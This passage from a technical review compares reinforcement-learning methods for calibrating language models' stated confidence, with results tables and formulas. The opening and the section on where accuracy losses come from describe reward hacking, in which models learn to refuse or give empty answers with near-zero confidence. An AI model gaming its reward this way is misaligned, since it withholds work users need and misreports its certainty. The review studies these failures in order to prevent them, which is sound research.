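Separate blocks have a clear advantage with the logarithmic score. When Pavlenko and colleagues added this score to the correctness reward in ordinary GRPO, the model often learned to refuse to answer and state a confidence near zero. This is confidence reward hacking. In one example, the model wrote "Unable to determine" with a confidence of 0.001, which gets a reward of about −0.001. An attempt with a 30% chance of success and an honest confidence of 0.30 has an expected reward of −0.31, made up of 0.30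 for correctness and −0.61 from the logarithmic score. Attempting a problem has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of success is above about 65%.

With separate blocks, the confidence penalty does not affect the solution's advantage, so the model no longer benefits from refusing to answer. Training the 7-billion-parameter base model with the logarithmic score gave 69.7% accuracy on MATH-500 after 512 steps and 76.7% after 1,024, with an ECE of 0.03 at both points. Developers can therefore choose from more scoring rules when the rewards are separate.

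### CREDO

DCPO and Blockwise Advantage Estimation still train confidence by sampling a number and rewarding it. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that sampling itself adds error. If a model writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 half the time when the target is 0.7, its average is correct, but its expected squared error is 0.01. They also found that the stated confidences of models trained with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO clustered on a few values. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, describe DCPO's confidence distribution as balanced and continuous.

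CREDO avoids sampling by reading token probabilities in a slot after the model's written analysis. It reserves two tokens for this slot, $H$ and $L$, and the confidence is the probability of $H$ as a share of the two:

$$c=\frac{P(H)}{P(H)+P(L)}$$

The answer segment gets an advantage based on correctness and format. The analysis gets an advantage based on how close $c$ is to a target that mixes the response's outcome with group accuracy, as in DCPO. The confidence itself is trained directly with the gradient of the squared error, as option probabilities are in PRDO.

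Squared error is a proper score, but the mixed target still moves confidence away from the true probability. Fan and colleagues prove that the best confidence under this target is a weighted average of the answer's chance of being right and the model's average accuracy on the question. With eight responses and equal weight on outcome and group accuracy, the weights are 0.5625 and 0.4375. On a question with 50% average accuracy, the best confidence is then 0.725 for an answer with a 90% chance of being right and 0.275 for an answer with a 10% chance. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that matching average accuracy on each question does not guarantee calibration.

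CREDO also uses confidence to adjust how much the model learns from each answer. A response whose outcome differs sharply from its confidence gets a larger weight in the answer update, because a confident mistake or an unexpected success carries more information. Gao and colleagues report a setting of 0.25 for maths, which limits this weight to between 0.75 and 1.25. The answer update still depends on confidence, so the separation is deliberately incomplete.

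Fan and colleagues report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared on maths and code. Gao and colleagues found mixed results when they compared CREDO with PRDO, but they used a modified version of CREDO. Their formulas match the original, but they read the ordinary words "high" and "low" instead of two reserved tokens, used groups of four instead of eight, and capped the analysis at 128 tokens. They also modified RLCR to ask for a confidence straight after the answer, without the written analysis of uncertainty.

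The saturation seen in CREDO has a basis in the original loss. Its gradient is proportional to $(c-t)\,c(1-c)$, and the factor $c(1-c)$ shrinks as confidence approaches 1. For a target of 0.25, the gradient at a confidence of 0.99 is about 13 times smaller than at 0.70, even though the error is larger. A logarithmic loss would not have this factor.

### Separate policies for separate rewards

Dividing a response into blocks works when each reward depends mainly on its own block. The confidence reward does, but the rewards for rationale support and correctness do not. The model reaches its answer through the rationale, so both rewards would still have to apply to the same reasoning tokens.

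PRISM, which Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, propose, separates rewards without dividing the text. It trains one version of the model for each reward, plus a negative version that learns the kinds of responses that fail on any reward. At each token, it combines their raw token scores (logits):

$$z=\sum_k \alpha_k z_k-\gamma z_-,\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1$$

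Here $z_k$ are the scores from the version trained on reward $k$, and $z_-$ are those from the negative version. The weights $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ set how much each version counts. All versions share one language model and differ only in a short trainable prefix. A user can change the balance between rewards without retraining, but with $N$ rewards, generating each token requires running $N+1$ versions.

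Liang and colleagues object that GDPO's normalised sum still implicitly weights the rewards, because conflicting rewards compete in one update. The objection is fair, since each reward's weight depends on its spread within the group. But PRISM's combined policy also solves a weighted objective, although the user can choose the weights after training. The versions trained on different rewards also update the same underlying model, so their gradients can still interfere.

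On two sets of science questions, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 62.7 overall when trained with PRISM and 45.0 with GDPO. Much of this gain came from better formatting. On GPQA, the harder set, 81% of responses were correctly formatted with PRISM, compared with 26% with GDPO, while accuracy was 33% compared with 28%. For Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM's overall score was only 0.6 points higher than the next-best method's.

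The reported 8-point gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B appears to be wrong. PRISM's GPQA average is listed as 58.5, but its three components average 47.6. With 47.6, the gain over GDPO would be 2.6 points.

Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on format, accuracy, tool use, helpfulness and safety, but not on calibrated confidence. Calibration would be difficult because changing the weights after training could change how often the answers are right. Confidence calibrated under one set of weights might therefore be miscalibrated under another.

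## How much accuracy is given up for calibration

A model trained on a combined reward must use the same weights to answer correctly and to report calibrated confidence, so its accuracy may fall even when the reward never favors wrong answers. RLCR is the usual baseline for such rewards. Damani and colleagues tested it on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, using several methods of obtaining confidence.

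### RLCR on HotpotQA and maths

Training started from Qwen2.5-7B and used GRPO, without dividing advantages by each group's standard deviation, and with 32 responses sampled per question. One model was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model often could not answer reliably. Another model was trained on 15,000 problems from the Big-Math collection, all with numerical answers that a program can check almost without error.

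The table compares RLCR with correctness-only training. The classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model, reads the question and the correctness-only model's response and predicts whether the answer is right. The "Unfamiliar" results are averages over six other test sets for the HotpotQA models and five for the maths models.

| Training set and method | Accuracy, % | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy, % | Unfamiliar ECE |
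|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only with classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Maths, before training | 56.1 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
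| Maths, correctness only with classifier | 72.9 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5 | 0.33 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9 | 0.25 |
| Maths, supervised warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8 | 0.18 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on maths. Each HotpotQA accuracy has a 95% interval of about 3 points either way, so neither loss is distinguishable from zero. Accuracy was also slightly lower with RLCR when Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment on two other models. OLMo-2 7B scored 61.3% with RLCR and 61.7% without, and Qwen3-8B scored 61.8% and 62.7%. The true loss could plausibly be up to about a point, but is unlikely to be much larger in this setting. The improvement in calibration varied more than the loss of accuracy. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 on OLMo-2, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 on Qwen3-8B.

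The classifier can't reduce accuracy, because it doesn't change the answers. On maths it matched RLCR's ECE and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. However, a developer has to train and run two large models. The classifier also transferred less well than RLCR to unfamiliar tasks, although a version trained on squared error came close, with an ECE of 0.27 compared with RLCR's 0.25.

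### Confidence on unfamiliar tasks

An average ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still high, and it combines overconfidence on some datasets with underconfidence on others. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA correctly answered 12% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, with an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA it answered 91% correctly, with an ECE of 0.30. If nearly all the error was overconfidence on SimpleQA and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, the model's mean confidence was about 0.46 on SimpleQA and 0.61 on CommonsenseQA.

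The model trained only for correctness outputs a confidence of 85–100% on every question. It looks better calibrated on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.09, only because its 91% accuracy there happens to fall within that range. On SimpleQA, the same confidence range gives an ECE of 0.88.

On unfamiliar tasks, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA was more accurate than the correctness-only model (56.2% compared with 53.9%), almost entirely because of two maths sets. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 46.8% before training to 38.6% with correctness-only training, but only to 45.4% with RLCR. The maths-trained RLCR model was less accurate than its correctness-only counterpart on the science questions of GPQA (43.3% compared with 50.0%) and on SimpleQA (12.0% compared with 15.2%). SimpleQA has over 4,000 questions, so sampling error is unlikely to explain that gap, but differences between training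 runs could.

### What the supervised warm-up cost

The largest loss of accuracy in the table occurred when a short supervised stage preceded RLCR. The maths model's analyses of its own uncertainty had been generic, so Damani and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write a detailed analysis of each of 500 solutions from the untrained model, then trained the model to imitate the results. Calibration improved on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

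They first suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier abilities. When they read the responses, they found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that told the model not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%. Unfamiliar ECE rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21.

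About 6 of the 8.7 accuracy points lost relative to correctness-only training came from a formatting habit. Damani and colleagues attribute the habit to the long training on maths, but the model trained with plain RLCR on the same maths problems didn't develop it. The warm-up must have contributed, perhaps because it taught the answer format using only maths examples.

### Whether written analysis improves confidence

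Unlike correctness-only training, RLCR also rewards the model based on its stated confidence and has it write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence as a number. To separate the effects of these two differences, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis at test time and told the correctness-only model to write one.

| HotpotQA model | Written analysis | Accuracy, % | Tokens | ECE |
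|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 62.1 | 249 | 0.03 |
| RLCR | No | 61.7 | 113 | 0.09 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.3 | 224 | 0.34 |
| Correctness only | No | 63.0 | 92 | 0.37 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Analysis without the reward lowered ECE by only 0.03, while the reward without analysis at test time left ECE at 0.09. For a system that must answer quickly, saving more than half the tokens may justify the extra 0.06 in ECE. The test does not show how well a model would do if it never practised writing the analysis, because the RLCR model wrote analyses throughout training.

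Damani and colleagues also tested whether the analysis contains information about correctness. They trained one set of classifiers on RLCR responses, with the confidence number removed, and another on correctness-only responses. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted correctness better from the RLCR responses, while those with 7 billion did about equally well on both. The analysis seems to spell out doubts that a larger model can already infer from the solution, though this doesn't prove that the RLCR model bases its confidence number on the analysis.

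In one example, calibration made a wrong answer easier to catch but did not stop the model from guessing. Asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the RLCR model gave a wrong name with 25% confidence and wrote that the person was not well known in the field. The correctness-only model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence.

### Turning confidence back into accuracy

When a model answers a question several times, weighting each response's vote by its stated confidence can recover some accuracy. If three responses give answer A with a confidence of 0.3 each and two give B with 0.8 each, A wins a plain majority vote by three to two, but B wins the weighted vote by 1.6 to 0.9.

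Damani and colleagues tested weighting votes by confidence with the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model on seven datasets. On average, it gave higher accuracy than plain voting at the same number of samples. It also did better than picking the single most confident response, and better than two methods based on the probability of the generated text.

Weighted voting works less well when a model is confident in several mutually exclusive answers. If its average confidence is 0.7 in one answer and 0.6 in a competing one, the total is 1.3, but consistent probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The RLCR model's totals stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar tasks, though they were still closer to 1 than the correctness-only model's totals.

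### Supervised and reinforcement learning for decisions

Writing an analysis and a confidence score for every message may take too long for a content filter. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's AWS AI Labs studied confidence taken from the answer probability, which needs no extra text, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples per task. The two tasks were answering CommonsenseQA questions and labeling messages from an OpenAI moderation dataset as safe or unsafe. They also tested the models on OpenBookQA and XSTest, a second safety dataset, without training on either.

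Supervised training taught the models to output the right label directly. GRPO rewarded correct labels and let the models reason first. A third method added a calibration loss to GRPO. The table shows the averages for each method over the three model sizes.

| Test set | Accuracy, supervised / GRPO / GRPO with calibration loss, % | ECE, same order |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 76.3 / 79.8 / 78.4 | 0.074 / 0.187 / 0.131 |
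| OpenBookQA | 86.9 / 91.1 / 92.5 | 0.046 / 0.077 / 0.030 |
| OpenAI moderation | 86.5 / 88.5 / 88.9 | 0.042 / 0.113 / 0.076 |
| XSTest | 83.0 / 84.6 / 85.4 | 0.090 / 0.153 / 0.103 |

GRPO was about 3 points more accurate than supervised training, but its ECE was much higher. Yaldiz and colleagues present this as a trade-off between the two kinds of training. The two also differ in whether the model reasons, so the comparison can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from the reward.

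Their next experiments suggest that reasoning is a major cause. They sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, and in 95% to nearly 100% of them the answer token had a probability above 0.99, so GRPO had almost no cautious responses to reinforce. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite label. The model switched its answer in 92–100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. After a rationale, the answer probability mostly measures how clearly the text points to a label, which is weak evidence of whether the label is right.

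The calibration loss therefore acts on the answer token directly. That token receives no GRPO advantage. Its probabilities $u_k$ over the $K$ options are instead trained with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cal}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}t_k\log u_k$$

If the answer is right, the target $t_k$ is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If the answer is wrong, every option has a target of $1/K$. Yaldiz and colleagues do not use the correct label as the target for wrong answers, because the model might then learn to write reasoning for one label and output another.

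This choice leaves some overconfidence. If there are $K$ options and the chosen one has a chance $p$ of being right, its average target is $p+(1-p)/K$. With two options and $p=0.7$, that is 0.85. At the 88.9% accuracy reached on the moderation data, the same formula puts the average target 5.6 points above the accuracy, which could account for most of the remaining ECE of 0.076.

The added loss lowered ECE by 0.03 to 0.08 compared with plain GRPO in all twelve combinations of model and test set. Accuracy changes ranged from −2.7 to +2.5 points and averaged +0.3. Yaldiz and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its performance on the test set, which makes the results somewhat optimistic, and they don't report repeated runs.

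Correcting a model's confidence after training is a strong alternative to training for calibration. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve that maps the model's confidence to its observed accuracy on labelled examples, without changing its answers. Applied to plain GRPO, it gave a lower ECE than the calibration loss alone in five of six comparisons on the two safety datasets. Applying it after the calibration loss gave a still lower ECE in five of six. The training method is most useful where it improves on this simple correction, as it clearly did for the two smaller models on XSTest, which the correction was not fitted to.

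### The methods side by side

It is hard to compare how much accuracy *RLCR* and its successors give up, because they come from different laboratories. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* makes the comparison easier by training the same model, Qwen3-8B, with each of five existing methods and testing the results on the same eight maths sets. Besides RLCR, DCPO and ReDoubt, the methods include CoCA, in which the model states its confidence before answering, and C3RL, which also trains correctness and confidence together.

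The table gives each method's change relative to correctness-only training.

| Method | Model | Test | Accuracy, points | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | −0.9 | −0.34 |
| RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B | Three maths sets | −0.2 | −0.16 |
| RLCR | Qwen3-8B | Eight maths sets | +1.2 | −0.17 |
| ReDoubt | Qwen3-8B | Eight maths sets | +1.4 | −0.15 |
| DCPO | Qwen3-8B | Eight maths sets | +0.5 | −0.19 |
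| CoCA | Qwen3-8B | Eight maths sets | −0.5 | −0.12 |
| C3RL | Qwen3-8B | Eight maths sets | +1.5 | −0.03 |
| RL-ARC | Qwen2.5-7B | Six maths sets | −0.4 | −0.22 |
| RLCM | 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Five maths sets | −0.3 | −0.04 |
| CoRA | Three models, 7B to 9B | MathQA | −0.8 to +1.6 | −0.01 to −0.04 |
| CoRA | Three models, 7B to 9B | MedQA | −2.4 to +1.0 | −0.01 to +0.05 |
| GRPO with calibration loss | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | CommonsenseQA | −2.7 to +0.1 | −0.04 to −0.08 |
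| PRDO | Four models, 0.6B to 3.8B | MMLU-Pro | +2.6 to +4.1 | Brier score only |

Only the five rows for Qwen3-8B share a setup. The others differ in training data, prompts, test questions and confidence signal, so a larger number in one row does not show that its method is better. Even with the same model, Qwen3-8B, RLCR gained 1.2 points of accuracy over correctness-only training in the shared maths comparison but lost 0.9 points when Damani and colleagues trained the model on HotpotQA.

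### Where accuracy losses come from

Some accuracy losses come from rewarding wrong answers. Damani and colleagues continued training their correctness-only model on the Brier term alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so both accuracy and ECE fell to zero. When they applied the same reward only to the analysis and confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53, meaning the confidence scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

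A correctness reward prevents this collapse only if it is large enough relative to the confidence penalty. When Tan and colleagues doubled the weight of RLCR's Brier term, accuracy on the hardest third of a HotpotQA variant was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% for correctness-only training. The logarithmic score carries a similar risk because its penalty has no limit. Damani and colleagues gave a model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had it predict the next draw. With the logarithmic score, the model almost always refused to answer and gave a confidence of 0, while RLCR reached 34.4% accuracy. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not collapse, but its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

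Training can also fail to reach the optimum of a sound reward. Before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of the confidences stated by Qwen3-8B on maths problems were below 0.5. A model can only learn from numbers it samples. If it states confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the expected reward changes with the raw score $\eta_i$ of that number at the rate

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

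where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average over all the numbers the model might state. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model states either 0.95 or 0.60. Under the Brier score, the push towards 0.60 is about 13 times weaker when the model states it 2% of the time than when it states it half the time.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that the mean confidence of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 during 437 steps of GRPO with an RLCR-style reward, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The run was only lightly tuned. Supervised training from the same starting point reduced its ECE to 0.03, so the model could express calibrated confidence.

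*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proposes CalibSFT, which widens the model's range of stated confidence before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target that combines its own correctness with the group's accuracy, as in DCPO. Supervised training then uses the same number of responses for each target value. It trains confidence on all of them but reasoning only on the correct ones, so the model does not learn to imitate its mistakes. Starting RLCR from this point raised maths accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2% and lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086. All five methods improved in both accuracy and calibration, which suggests that a poor starting point caused part of the apparent trade-off.

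Poor optimisation can also reduce accuracy directly. Tan and colleagues tested a reward that gives no credit for wrong answers, yet accuracy on the easy problems of a maths dataset fell to 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for correctness-only training.

Forgetting is a third cause, but reinforcement learning can produce it without any reward for confidence. In the shared Qwen3-8B comparison, correctness-only training on maths lowered accuracy on eight general reasoning sets from 45.4% to 43.9%. The five combined methods ended between 43.4% and 44.0%, so adding a confidence reward changed accuracy by about half a point at most.

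The choice of metric can also create or hide a trade-off. When a model's confidence is always near 1, its ECE is close to its error rate, so any gain in accuracy lowers ECE without making confidence more informative. Yaldiz and colleagues saw this on CommonsenseQA, where GRPO raised the smallest model's accuracy by 6.2 points and lowered its ECE by 5.5 points while its confidences stayed near 1.

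ECE can also improve while the ranking of answers gets worse. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning cut ECE on the general reasoning sets from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. One reason a low ECE can come with a poor ranking is that stated confidences cluster, as Fan and colleagues observed, so many right and wrong answers have the same score. A developer who wants to send doubtful answers to a person needs their scores to differ from those of other answers, and may reasonably accept a slightly higher ECE for a better ranking.
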